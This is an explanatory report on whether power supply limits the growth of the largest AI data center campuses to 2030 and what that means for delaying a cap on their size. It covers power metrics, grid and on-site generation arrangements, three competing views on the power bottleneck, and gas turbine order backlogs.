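# How Far Power Supply Limits the Largest AI Campuses to 2030, and What That Means for Delaying a Cap on Their Size

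## How an AI campus is powered and what a size cap would limit

An AI campus is a single location whose buildings hold the chips that train and run AI models, and share power and networking. The largest now need as much electricity as a big city; San Diego draws about 800 megawatts (MW) on average. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the size of these campuses from satellite images and permits. In early November 2026, its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 MW for computing hardware. A later edition of Epoch AI's database gives first place to Colossus 2 in Memphis, which is owned by SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) and has 1,246 MW. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

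Whether sites of that size open on time depends heavily on electricity. Gas turbines are so scarce that new orders won't arrive until after 2030, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the industry. Grid connections take years, and air permits and pipelines can be delayed. Companies have responded by building their own power plants beside their campuses. Governments lose little by waiting to cap the size of AI sites if the shortages hold the biggest ones back until 2030 anyway, but they lose more if companies can get around the shortages by paying more.

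### Power, energy and three measures of size

Power is the rate at which electricity flows, and energy is the total amount that flows over a period. A machine that draws one megawatt (MW) for an hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh). Seattle uses about 9 million MWh a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of about 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt (GW). A campus needs enough generators or a large enough grid connection to supply its power, and the amount of gas it burns and pollution it emits in a year depends on how much energy it uses.

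The power figure for a campus depends on what is counted. IT power is the electrical capacity that serves the computing hardware alone. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is the power usage effectiveness (PUE). Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the giant cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators, unless evidence from the site suggests otherwise. Peak PUE should be a little higher than the yearly average that companies publish, because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google's average for 2025 was 1.09.

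A campus with 1,000 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.3 needs 1,300 MW of facility power. It will rarely draw that much. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption at these sites is typically 60–80% of capacity, which for this campus would be 780 to 1,040 MW, or roughly 7 to 9 million MWh a year. Its suppliers must still be able to deliver the full 1,300 MW when the chips are busy and the weather is hot.

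If the campus makes its own electricity, its nameplate capacity, the output of its generators with every unit running at full rating, must be higher still, because machines break down and need servicing. For example, a campus with a load of 1,300 MW and four 400 MW turbines has a nameplate capacity of 1,600 MW, but only 1,200 MW is available when one turbine is out, so it needs a fifth turbine or must switch off some chips. With smaller engines, each failure removes less capacity, but the campus still needs spares. Holbrook and colleagues describe an OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 GW of IT power and more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW. That is at least 2,125 MW of nameplate capacity, or about 1.5 MW of engines for each megawatt of computing. At the same ratio, the campus in the 1,000 MW example would need about 1,500 MW of engines.

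### Where the published figures come from

Few companies publish the IT power of a site, so outsiders have to work it out. Epoch AI does so in two ways. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Analysts count the cooling units, estimate the capacity of each from its type, its fans and the floor space it takes up, and then calculate:

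IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. When the type and number of chips are known, a more reliable formula applies:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Here the factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers themselves.

In the two cases where Epoch AI later obtained a site's true cooling capacity, its cooling model was almost exactly right. The model's results were 77% to 118% of other reference values, such as estimates from chip counts. Misidentifying the type of cooler can cause much larger errors. At Fairwater Wisconsin, analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. About 80% of the estimates of IT power should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The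 1,037 MW estimate for New Carlisle therefore corresponds to a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 MW, and the difference between New Carlisle and Colossus 2 is well within the error. Estimates for planned sites may also prove wrong because the company changes its plans.

Mixing up facility power and IT power causes as much confusion as estimation error. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that several sites would cross 1 GW of facility power in 2026, which is only about 770 MW of IT power at the typical ratio of facility to IT power (PUE) of 1.3. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW of facility power for Fairwater Wisconsin by late 2027. The current figure of 2,263 MW is about a third lower, but it measures IT power. At a PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, it equals 2.7 to 3.2 GW of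 facility power. The change of measure therefore explains between nearly half and most of the apparent cut, depending on the PUE, but it does not explain the delay in the projected date.

There are at least three figures for the size of Project Jupiter, Oracle's campus for OpenAI in New Mexico. Epoch AI projects 1.75 GW of IT power, Holbrook and colleagues put the IT power at 1.3 GW, and the planned on-site power plant would have a capacity of 2.45 GW. Estimates based on permits can be too low or too high. The backup generators listed in an air permit were once a fair guide to a site's peak load, but the largest campuses increasingly install fewer than they would need to run in full. A permit for a main power plant may cover equipment that nobody has bought. At a campus called Nexus Hubbard, the pending permit covers 5,230 MW of generation, but the gas contract would supply enough fuel for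 only about 750 MW.

### Four ways to supply a campus

On-site generation is often called "behind-the-meter" power because it is on the customer's side of the utility's meter, which marks the boundary with the grid. Holbrook and colleagues distinguish four arrangements according to what the grid connection does.

A grid-supplied campus draws all its power from the grid and runs any on-site generators only when the grid fails. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is to get its power from the grid, but it will still depend on gas. The local utility, Entergy, is building gas plants to power the campus, and those plants need a new 13-mile pipeline, due in February 2028. Some companies now omit backup generation. Microsoft left it out for the AI chips at its Fairwater campus in Atlanta because it had chosen a site with dependable utility power.

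A grid-parallel campus can draw on the grid and on its own plant at the same time. Such campuses depend on the grid to very different degrees, as three cases from Holbrook and colleagues show. Each case is a campus with a total load of 1,000 MW.

| Configuration | On-site generation | Most it may import | At full load | If the on-site plant stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-led | 250 MW | 1,000 MW | Imports 750 MW | Grid covers everything |
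| Plant-led, full connection | 1,200 MW | 1,000 MW | Can run without imports | Grid covers everything |
| Plant-led, small connection | 1,200 MW | 250 MW | Needs at least 750 MW from its own plant | 750 MW short |

The small connection is attractive because a utility can often provide 250 MW sooner than 1,000 MW. But whenever the campus's own plant fails, the campus must find 750 MW elsewhere or shut down that much computing.

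With an export-only connection, the on-site plant powers the campus and may sell its surplus to the grid, but the campus may not buy power from the grid. The connection still helps the campus because its plant runs in step with every other generator on the network, and their combined spinning mass steadies the supply when demand jumps.

An off-grid campus has no working grid connection and must keep its own power supply steady. OpenAI's Shackelford campus is off-grid, and Google is installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines in Armstrong County, Texas. Off-grid projects typically plan to have power 99% or 99.9% of the time, which allows roughly 88 or 9 hours of outages a year. Developers expect a later grid connection to cut outages by a further factor of ten.

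Campuses move between these arrangements as they grow. The most popular plan, according to Holbrook and colleagues, is bridge power, in which on-site generators run the campus until the utility connects it, then stay as backup or move to another site. Colossus 1, xAI's first large site in Memphis, used bridge power. OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, was also planned to start on its own gas plant and add grid power as it expanded. A slow grid connection need not delay such a campus's opening, but it may still limit how far the campus can grow.

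### What has to arrive before a site can run

Besides electricity, an AI campus needs chips, finished buildings with cooling, and several thousand construction workers; about 3,000 people were on the Abilene site in July 2025. Its electricity must come from either a grid connection or its own power plant, which requires generators, transformers and switchgear, an air permit, and a firm supply of fuel. Developers need money before they can secure most of this. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a plant for 1 GW of IT power costs about $5 billion. Financing can stall because lenders want a signed customer, the customer wants a credible timetable, and the timetable depends on equipment deposits that the developer cannot afford without a loan.

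The slowest necessary item sets the opening date. Because a grid connection and an on-site plant are substitutes, the rule has three parts:

- The campus opens at the latest of three dates: chips, buildings and power.
- Power arrives at the earlier of two dates: the grid connection and the on-site plant.
- The on-site plant is ready at the latest of three dates: generating equipment, permit and fuel.

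Suppose, as an invented example, that a campus's chips and buildings are ready 24 months after the start, but its grid connection takes 60. If the company builds its own gas plant, the engines take 20 months, the air permit 14 and the gas pipeline 30, so the campus opens in month 30. That is two and a half years sooner than with the grid connection, but the finished buildings still stand idle for six months. Paying extra for faster engines would gain nothing. Paying for gas by truck until the pipeline is ready, a service some power suppliers already sell, could recover all six months. This limits the claim that companies can buy their way out of a power shortage, because money helps only when it can speed up the item that finishes last. Among the sites in Epoch AI's first survey, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from one year to 3.6 years. Large campuses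 open in stages, and each stage has its own slowest item.

### A cap in megawatts and a cap in computing capacity

A facility cap is an agreed upper limit on the power or computing capacity of a single AI site. A cap in megawatts has to specify whether it applies to IT power, facility power or nameplate capacity. If governments cap IT power at 1,000 MW, the example campus is exactly at the limit. If they cap facility power at 1,000 MW, the campus can have only about 770 MW of computing. If they cap nameplate capacity at 1,000 MW, a campus with Shackelford's margin of spare engines could run about 660 MW, and the rule would penalize operators for keeping spare engines for reliability.

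The alternative is to cap computing capacity, usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same peak speed. Epoch AI calculates that speed for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, the format it believes most leading training runs use. A campus under a fixed power cap could still add computing capacity, because each generation of chips does more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) projects that the site's IT power will grow about sixfold, from 369 MW in mid-2026 to 2,263 MW in 2028, while its computing capacity grows tenfold, from 446,000 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

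Chips also differ between companies and countries. At Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, 170 MW supports only 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The last two columns below apply two hypothetical caps to each site, using its ratio of computing to power.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Computing allowed by a cap of 1,000 MW | IT power allowed by a cap of 1 million H100-equivalents |
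|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480,000 | 2,100 MW |
| New Carlisle, 2026 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790,000 | 1,270 MW |
| Abilene, 2026 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240,000 | 810 MW |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, planned for 2028 | 2,263 MW | 4,528,000 | 2,000,000 | 500 MW |

A cap of 1,000 MW would thus leave Huawei with well under half the computing capacity that OpenAI could have at Abilene, which may make Beijing reluctant to accept a power cap. The cap would also restrict computing less each year, as chips do more with each megawatt. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven, which is growth of about 2.3 times and 3.3 times a year. Computing per megawatt at the record-holding sites has therefore grown by roughly 40% a year, and Epoch AI's *AI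 energy use* gives about the same rate for AI hardware in general. If that rate continues, a site held at a fixed number of megawatts could have 2.7 times as much computing capacity after three years. The same applies to a site limited by electricity shortages, because a company that cannot get more power can still replace its chips with more efficient ones.

An advantage of megawatts is that outsiders can check them, because cooling equipment and substations are hard to hide. The number of H100-equivalents depends on which chips are inside, which analysts often have to infer from the owner's purchases. The check on megawatts is rough, given the factor of 1.4, and it works poorly on Amazon's standard buildings, which show no obvious cooling equipment from above.

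Either cap also needs a rule for what counts as one site. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than 10 km apart as one site if they share an operator or hardware owner, whether or not a network connects them. A company facing a cap could build two campuses farther apart and link them by fiber-optic cable. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, expects developers to do this if single sites run short of power.

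The downside of delaying a cap is the additional site capacity that exists by the time it starts, and what that capacity has made possible. This downside is small if the largest sites would have stayed below the cap in the meantime, and it grows with every site that passes the cap before it takes effect.

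## Three views on whether power sets the pace

Whether the largest sites outgrow a cap before it starts depends on how much the electricity shortage limits their growth, and analysts disagree about that. On the bottleneck view, power plants and transmission lines take so long to build that they set the pace of AI construction. On the price view, power is scarce but for sale, and AI companies can afford to pay far more than the usual price. On the access view, the United States already has enough electricity, but the rules for connecting to the grid keep new campuses from using it. If the access view is right, sites could grow slowly for years and then quickly once the rules change.

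### Power as a bottleneck

The fullest case for this view is *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity.

The argument starts from the claim that companies can build data centers much faster than utilities can build new grid infrastructure. EPRI, the electric utilities' research institute, agrees that this is often true. CSIS, citing SemiAnalysis figures, says more than 80 GW of data centers could open in the United States by 2030. S&P Global reports grid connection queues of six years or more in key markets, and CSIS puts the wait at up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market.

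CSIS then argues that the grid has no spare capacity to cover the gap. American nameplate capacity has grown by 172 GW since 2010, but much of the growth is wind and solar, which grid operators can't count on when power is most needed. PJM, the grid operator for a region stretching from Chicago to New Jersey, counts 84% of a coal plant's nameplate capacity as firm, 78% of a gas plant's and only 13% of a solar farm's. At those ratings, replacing 1,000 MW of coal takes about 6,500 MW of solar. When CSIS applied PJM's ratings to the whole country, it found that firm capacity had not grown since 2010 and might have shrunk. That did little harm while demand was flat, but now each new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of firm capacity in the same region. Because existing customers come first, capacity that only replaces a closed plant does nothing for data centers. Utilities are keeping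 coal plants open longer, which helps for now.

According to CSIS, new firm capacity can't arrive soon enough. Gas is the quickest firm source, but turbine makers already had so many orders in 2025 that a plant ordered then was unlikely to run before 2030. New nuclear plants will contribute mostly after 2030. CSIS expects a lot of solar and battery storage, which are faster to build, but it counts on gas to keep the supply dependable.

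Its last piece of evidence is how the companies behave. When choosing sites, developers care much more about what CSIS calls "speed-to-power", the time until a site gets electricity, than about the price of power or land. According to CSIS, the big cloud companies can't get enough electricity to run all the chips they already have.

Grid operators have given similar warnings. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026), a magazine essay that itself defends the access view, cites several. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, forecasts that it will be short of power in the summer of 2028. In 2025, PJM failed to buy enough future capacity to meet its projected demand, and its chief executive said, "We need capacity – a lot of capacity." Axios' *Future of Energy* describes the choice for PJM's region as more power or fewer data centers. *AI experts return from China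 stunned* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Goldman Sachs has warned that the grid could choke the industry's growth, and quotes a visitor to China's AI hubs who found that people there took the energy supply for granted.

This is strong evidence that new power plants will be late, but weaker evidence that data centers will be. In Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026), backlogs, queues and permits prevent much new generation from opening by 2030, even in a scenario with higher demand from data centers. The data centers in that scenario still get their electricity, because existing gas and coal plants run for more hours. Those plants can do this in most hours of the year, but not in the peak hours that the operators' warnings are about, when nearly every plant is already running.

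CSIS's argument also covers the whole country, whereas a facility cap applies to one site. A national power shortage could limit total computing while the largest campus kept growing because its owner outbid everyone else. Fairwater Wisconsin, at its full planned size, would take less than 3% of the 80 GW.

An earlier version of the bottleneck view does deal with single sites. In 2024 the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, projected that the largest training clusters would need about 5 GW by 2030. It expected companies to spread each cluster over several campuses because getting that much grid power to one place is hard. If IFP was right, power limits the size of a site even where it doesn't limit the size of a training run. But IFP recommended on-site generation as the most practical way to reach 5 GW, because new transmission lines and connections for power plants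 could take ten years.

### Power as a price

Researchers at Epoch AI have taken both sides of this question. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in 2024, named power as the constraint "likely to bind first", ahead of chip manufacturing. A 2025 paper, covered in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, repeated the concern. In December 2025, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Their essay appeared in *Gradient Updates*, an Epoch AI newsletter whose posts give their authors' opinions and not necessarily the institute's.

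SemiAnalysis has published the most detailed figures for this view. They support the argument that electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing and that a campus without power loses far more than the power would cost, so companies will pay whatever it takes to get power soonest.

Holbrook and colleagues price the power plant at about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Works in Progress expects the Stargate campus at Abilene, with a peak load of 1.2 GW, to cost well over $40 billion, so a plant big enough for the whole campus would add roughly a tenth to the cost. The $5 billion figure doesn't look like an underestimate. An earlier SemiAnalysis article, *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), gave installed prices of $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt for engines. At those prices, the 2.3 GW of engines planned for Shackelford County would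 cost $3.9 to $4.6 billion, or about $3 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Fuel cells cost about twice as much per kilowatt.

Fuel costs little compared with the revenue a campus can earn. A campus with 1 GW of IT power would spend $360 million a year on gas if it used 9 million MWh a year, its generators burned 10 million British thermal units (BTU) of gas per MWh, and gas cost $4 per million BTU. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a company renting out AI computing earns $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt, so fuel would take 3 or 4% of its revenue. If the price of gas doubled, the share would be only 6 or 7%.

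The revenue lost by waiting is much larger. Holbrook and colleagues claim that a gigawatt used to sell access to AI models can bring in up to $100 billion a year, with a gross margin (what is left after the direct costs of the service) of at least 90%. A margin of $90 billion a year would pay for a $5 billion plant in 20 days. The table below uses revenue instead of margin, and repeats the calculation with a tenth of that revenue. Its last column uses the invented example from the previous section, in which an on-site plant let a campus open 30 months before its grid connection.

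| Revenue per GW of IT power | Time to earn $5 billion | Time to earn $7.3 billion | Revenue from opening 30 months sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion a year | 18 days | 27 days | $250 billion |
| $10 billion a year | 6 months | 9 months | $25 billion |

The $7.3 billion allows for a shortage premium. Holbrook and colleagues found a resold place in a turbine maker's queue that cost 46% more than a factory order, with all costs included, and the column applies that premium to the entire plant. Even with the premium and the lower revenue, opening 30 months sooner brings in more than three times what the plant costs.

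The $100 billion figure is probably far too high for an average gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. At $10–12 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for roughly 3.3 to 4 GW. If each gigawatt earned $100 billion, Anthropic's revenue would be well over $300 billion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI together were on track to earn $20 billion in 2025, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, and even ten times that would fall well short. AI companies also use much of their computing for research and training, which customers don't pay for directly. The $100 billion figure may describe a gigawatt that serves paying customers all year, but a campus built mainly for training earns far less until its models go on sale.

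At the lower revenue, the answer depends on who owns the chips and whether the owner has already paid for them. A margin of 90% on $100 billion leaves direct costs of about $10 billion, which is close to what a gigawatt costs to rent. An AI company that rented a gigawatt for $10 billion and earned $10 billion from it would make no profit and have little reason to hurry. A cloud company that already owns the chips loses revenue every month they sit idle and go out of date, so a plant that saves more than six months pays for itself, leaving aside fuel and other running costs. If the cloud company hasn't bought the chips yet, it can postpone the purchase, and the delay costs it only the profit. With an assumed profit of 20%, or $2 billion a year, a $5 billion plant must save 30 months to break even, which is exactly the saving in the example. The plant would still be worth building in Northern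 Virginia if the wait there is seven years, but not where the utility can connect the campus in three years and the plant takes two to build.

This comparison somewhat overstates the extra cost of on-site power, because it counts the whole $5 billion as the cost of getting power sooner. Holbrook and colleagues report that a gigawatt grid connection now needs new generation too, commonly at a cost of several billion dollars. An on-site plant also keeps some value after the campus connects to the grid, since it can replace the diesel generators that the campus would otherwise buy for backup.

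The companies' purchases fit the price view. Pandey and colleagues observe that companies tend to buy from whichever supplier is still taking orders and has a credible delivery date, almost regardless of the machine's other qualities. One of Meta's gas plants in Ohio combines three models of turbine with piston engines, apparently because those machines were available in time, and the mix will complicate maintenance for years. High prices have also attracted new sellers. Boom Supersonic, a company founded to build passenger jets, has sold 1.2 GW of turbines to Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene campus. The Dwarkesh Podcast makes the same argument about labor. The United States has 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers, and big salary offers should draw enough of them to AI sites.

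SemiAnalysis sells the data and forecasts behind its articles to investors and companies in the industry, and advertises them throughout the articles. It gains from interest in on-site power, and readers can't check most of its order data without paying. But the bottleneck view also relies partly on SemiAnalysis, because CSIS uses its demand forecast and calls its tracking the best in the industry. The two sides largely agree on how much power companies want, but disagree on how much of it companies can buy by 2030.

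### Power behind a queue

Works in Progress accepts that electricity holds AI back but denies that the country is short of it. Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand is highest. In 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity stood unused half the time. A campus that stayed off the grid during peak hours could run on this spare capacity for the rest of the year.

According to the essay, the way grid operators hand out connections stops it. Before they connect a new power plant or a large consumer, engineers simulate its effect on the grid at peak load and list the upgrades it requires. They take requests in order of arrival and charge almost nothing for the study. Developers therefore file requests for projects with no customer, or for the same project in several places. When a project drops out, the engineers may have to redo the studies for those behind it. This lengthens the wait,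 which encourages developers to file still more requests. Pandey and colleagues describe the same cycle among data centers. In mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had requests for 35 GW, and 68% of that came from developers who didn't control the land.

The essay's first remedy is to auction places in a fast-track queue, so that developers who expect to gain the most from a connection get it first. It compares this with tradable fishing quotas, which ended the rush to catch a whole season's fish in a few days. A developer who expects even $10 billion a year from a gigawatt can outbid almost anyone, so auctions might speed up the largest AI campuses, which a facility cap is meant to limit.

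The second remedy is to connect large consumers before the upgrades are finished, on condition that they disconnect at peak times. Works in Progress cites a study that found most of the country could take on 76 GW of new demand if the new consumers disconnected for 22 hours a year. Each interruption would last a few hours at most, so batteries could cover it. At the essay's price of $1,300 per kilowatt for four-hour batteries, covering a campus with 1,300 MW of facility power would cost about $1.7 billion, a third of the price of an off-grid plant. If utilities offered such connections widely, many companies would not need to pay for their own plants.

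Other organizations blame procedure too. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, proposes that federal regulators let grid operators recover their costs only if they measurably shorten their studies. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* finds that the country is technically able to build the gas wells, pipelines and power plants it needs, and describes the main obstacles as institutional and regulatory.

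The access view's weak point is its promise of speed. Most of the delays that Works in Progress describes are in the queue for new power plants, which is separate from the queue for large consumers. The essay concedes that faster connections for power plants won't come soon enough for AI, so it puts more weight on flexible demand. It also mentions a survey in which power developers named building transmission lines as the top cause of delay, and an auction would not build those lines. Earlier reforms took years. Federal regulators told grid operators in 2023 to study projects in groups, and according to Pandey and colleagues the change was complete only in 2025. The backlog has still kept growing.

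### Where the views part

xAI's first site in Memphis fits all three views. It opened in 2024 with only 8 MW from the grid, according to Works in Progress, and xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines to run the rest. CSIS cites the site to show how scarce power is, since xAI accepted much higher costs to get it. Pandey and colleagues cite it to show that a company can start without the grid. Works in Progress uses it to show what a slow connection process forces companies to do. One case can't show which view is right, but the views also lead to different predictions about five things.

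The first disagreement is about equipment. CSIS bases its dates on the order books of GE, Mitsubishi and Siemens, the three big makers of gas turbines. Holbrook and colleagues reply that campuses can run on piston engines, fuel cells and resold turbine slots, none of which requires a new turbine order. If these sources can supply a site of several gigawatts before 2030, the turbine backlog matters much less than CSIS supposes.

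It's also uncertain whether off-grid plants work at this scale. Holbrook and colleagues admit that much of what developers are attempting has no precedent at this size or speed. Works in Progress calls off-grid power a stopgap, because the grid is more reliable and usually cheaper. Financing can also fail before the engineering is tested. Latitude Media's *The great electron race* describes how shares in Fermi, a startup planning a huge gas-powered campus in Texas, fell 34% in one day after a prospective tenant pulled out of a $150 million deal to help fund construction.

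Spending more can speed up equipment more easily than permits or fuel. Pandey and colleagues report that an air permit can take a year or more even in the fastest states, and paying more doesn't shorten a public comment period. CSIS calls access to gas at a reasonable price "a nonissue". The Atlantic Council's *To win the AI race the US needs an all-of-the-above energy strategy* (2025) doubts that production will surge, because investors often punish oil and gas companies for expanding. Holbrook and colleagues expect plenty of gas but worry about the pipelines needed to carry it to each site. For a single campus, the pipeline is the greater risk, since the site needs only a tiny share of national production but needs it all delivered to one place.

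The access view depends on whether utilities can connect large consumers sooner. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* reports that the International Energy Agency thinks flexible connections would help, but notes that they create no new transmission capacity. A campus that needs a new high-voltage line for its ordinary load must still wait for that line, even if it is willing to switch off at peak demand.

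The three views differ least on nuclear restarts. Pandey and colleagues expect no significant new nuclear supply within about three years, and CSIS expects most new nuclear supply to arrive after 2030. Restarted reactors are the main exception. CSIS expects Three Mile Island to return in 2028, while eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* gives the owner's target as 2027. The three reactors that CSIS considers candidates for a restart total about 2.2 GW, roughly the IT power planned for Fairwater Wisconsin alone. CSIS judges every other closed American reactor too far dismantled to bring back.

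## The gas turbine backlog and what it means for one site

The order books on which CSIS based its forecast have grown a lot since 2025. GE Vernova, the American member of the big three turbine makers, had 62 GW of gas turbines promised to customers in September 2025 and 122 GW a year later. A company that joins the back of the queue now will probably wait until the 2030s for delivery. But one campus needs only a small part of a maker's output, and a rich company can buy a place nearer the front.

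### How a gas turbine works, and why blades are scarce

A gas turbine works like a jet engine, except that the hot gas turns a generator instead of pushing an aircraft. A compressor draws in air and squeezes it to roughly 20 times its normal pressure. Burners mix in natural gas and light it. The hot gas expands through rows of blades attached to a shaft, which spins the shaft. More than half of the shaft's power drives the compressor, and the rest turns the generator.

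A simple-cycle plant releases its exhaust at around 600°C and turns about 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to boil water and runs a second turbine on the steam. This produces about 50% more power from the same gas, raising efficiency to about 60%. Because of the extra boilers, steam turbine and cooling equipment, a combined-cycle plant typically takes about three years to build, compared with one to two for a simple-cycle plant. A developer in a hurry can start with simple cycle and add the steam equipment later.

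A megawatt-hour is 3.41 million BTU, so a plant at 40% efficiency burns 3.41 ÷ 0.40, or about 8.5 million BTU of gas, for each megawatt-hour, and a plant at 60% burns 5.7 million. At $4 per million BTU, a campus that uses 9 million MWh a year would spend about $307 million a year on fuel with simple cycle and $205 million with combined cycle. The saving is roughly 1% of what Pandey and colleagues think a gigawatt of computing earns in rent, so it isn't worth opening a year late to get it. Tobias Hang, head of investor relations at the turbine maker Siemens Energy, said in June 2026 that speed is "currently more critical than efficiency", according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). A company that can't get enough gas turbines has a different reason to add steam turbines, because they let it get more power from each gas turbine.

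The largest turbines, called heavy-duty or large-frame, can produce 400 MW or more each. Aeroderivative turbines, which are jet engines adapted for power generation, produce about 30 to 50 MW. They cost more per megawatt but are much quicker to install.

For both kinds, the hardest parts to get are the blades and vanes in the hot section, just behind the burners. The blades spin with the shaft, while fixed vanes between them steer the gas. In the newest heavy-duty machines the gas arrives at around 1,600°C, above the melting point of the nickel alloys in the blades. Foundries therefore cast the blades hollow, so cooler air can flow through them, and add a ceramic coating. They grow many of the most heavily stressed blades as single crystals, because hot metal under strain tends to fail along the boundaries between crystals. Few foundries can do this, and they also make parts for jet engines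 and replacement blades for existing power plants.

Some turbine blades take 60 to 90 weeks to make, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*, so even a maker with no other customers would need more than a year to deliver a turbine, unless it had blades in stock. The rest of a five-year wait is time in the queue, which a buyer can skip by taking over another customer's place.

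### What the three makers have sold

Turbine makers report two kinds of commitment. A firm order is a contract for a turbine, while a slot reservation is a paid place in the production queue that the customer may later turn into an order. GE Vernova's headline figure combines the two. Utility Dive's *GE Vernova bullish on electrical infrastructure as turbine backlog grows* (2025) puts the total at 62 GW in September 2025, with 29 GW of firm orders and 33 GW of reservations. The total rose to 100 GW in March 2026 and 116 GW in June, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). GE Vernova (2026) reported 122 GW in its third-quarter results and forecast at least 130 GW by the end of the year.

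The company's chief executive, Scott Strazik, has since raised his expectations. MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*, a machine-written summary of a talk he gave in December 2026, reports that he expects 15 to 20 GW of new contracts in the fourth quarter, up from at least 13 GW. He expects at least 150 GW under contract by the end of 2027, including at least 90 GW of firm orders. GE Vernova would then have sold nearly everything it can make through 2032.

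GE Vernova's production capacity is growing more slowly than its orders. The company makes about 20 GW of turbines a year and plans to reach 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, according to Storrow (2026), in *Data centers drive gas demand — and help a turbine-maker*. It is expanding inside its existing factories, where it had installed 325 new machines by July and planned to add another 75 by the end of 2026. In the second quarter it took orders for 113 turbines, up from 47 a year earlier. Of the 113, 52 were its largest heavy-duty models.

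Siemens Energy had about 60 GW of firm gas turbine orders, excluding reservations, at the end of March 2026. *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) reports that over the next three months the company took 15 GW of new orders and shipped 6 GW, which raised the backlog to 69 GW. Clearing it at that rate would take almost three years, consistent with the delivery times of three years or more that the company quotes. Siemens Energy expected the total including reservations to be 90 to 100 GW by the end of September. In its annual results, published in November, orders at its gas division, which also services existing turbines, rose 45.9% to €32.8 billion, according to a Turkish report, *Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı*. The division's revenue in the final quarter rose 34.9% to €4.17 billion, according to *Siemens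 Energy Q4 Profit, Revenue Rise* (dpa-AFX, 2026).

Mitsubishi has a smaller backlog but quotes later delivery dates. It had orders for 35 GW of large turbines in August 2026 (Penrod, *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*, 2026). Javier Cavada, who runs its power business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said the wait for a new turbine had grown from two years just after the pandemic to five years or more. He was signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034 (S&P Global, *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026). The parent company raised its annual revenue and profit forecasts in November (dpa-AFX, *Mitsubishi Heavy Industries H1 Profit Climbs, Lifts FY26 Outlook; Bust Stock Drops*, 2026).

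| Maker | Orders not yet delivered | With reservations | Output | Delivery of new orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 29 GW (September 2025) | 122 GW (September 2026) | 20 GW a year, rising to 30 GW in 2030 | Mostly 2030 to 2032 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW (June 2026) | 90–100 GW (forecast for September 2026) | 6 GW in the quarter to June 2026 | Three years or more |
| Mitsubishi | 35 GW, large turbines only (August 2026) | Not published | Due to double between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2030 | 2031 to 2034 |

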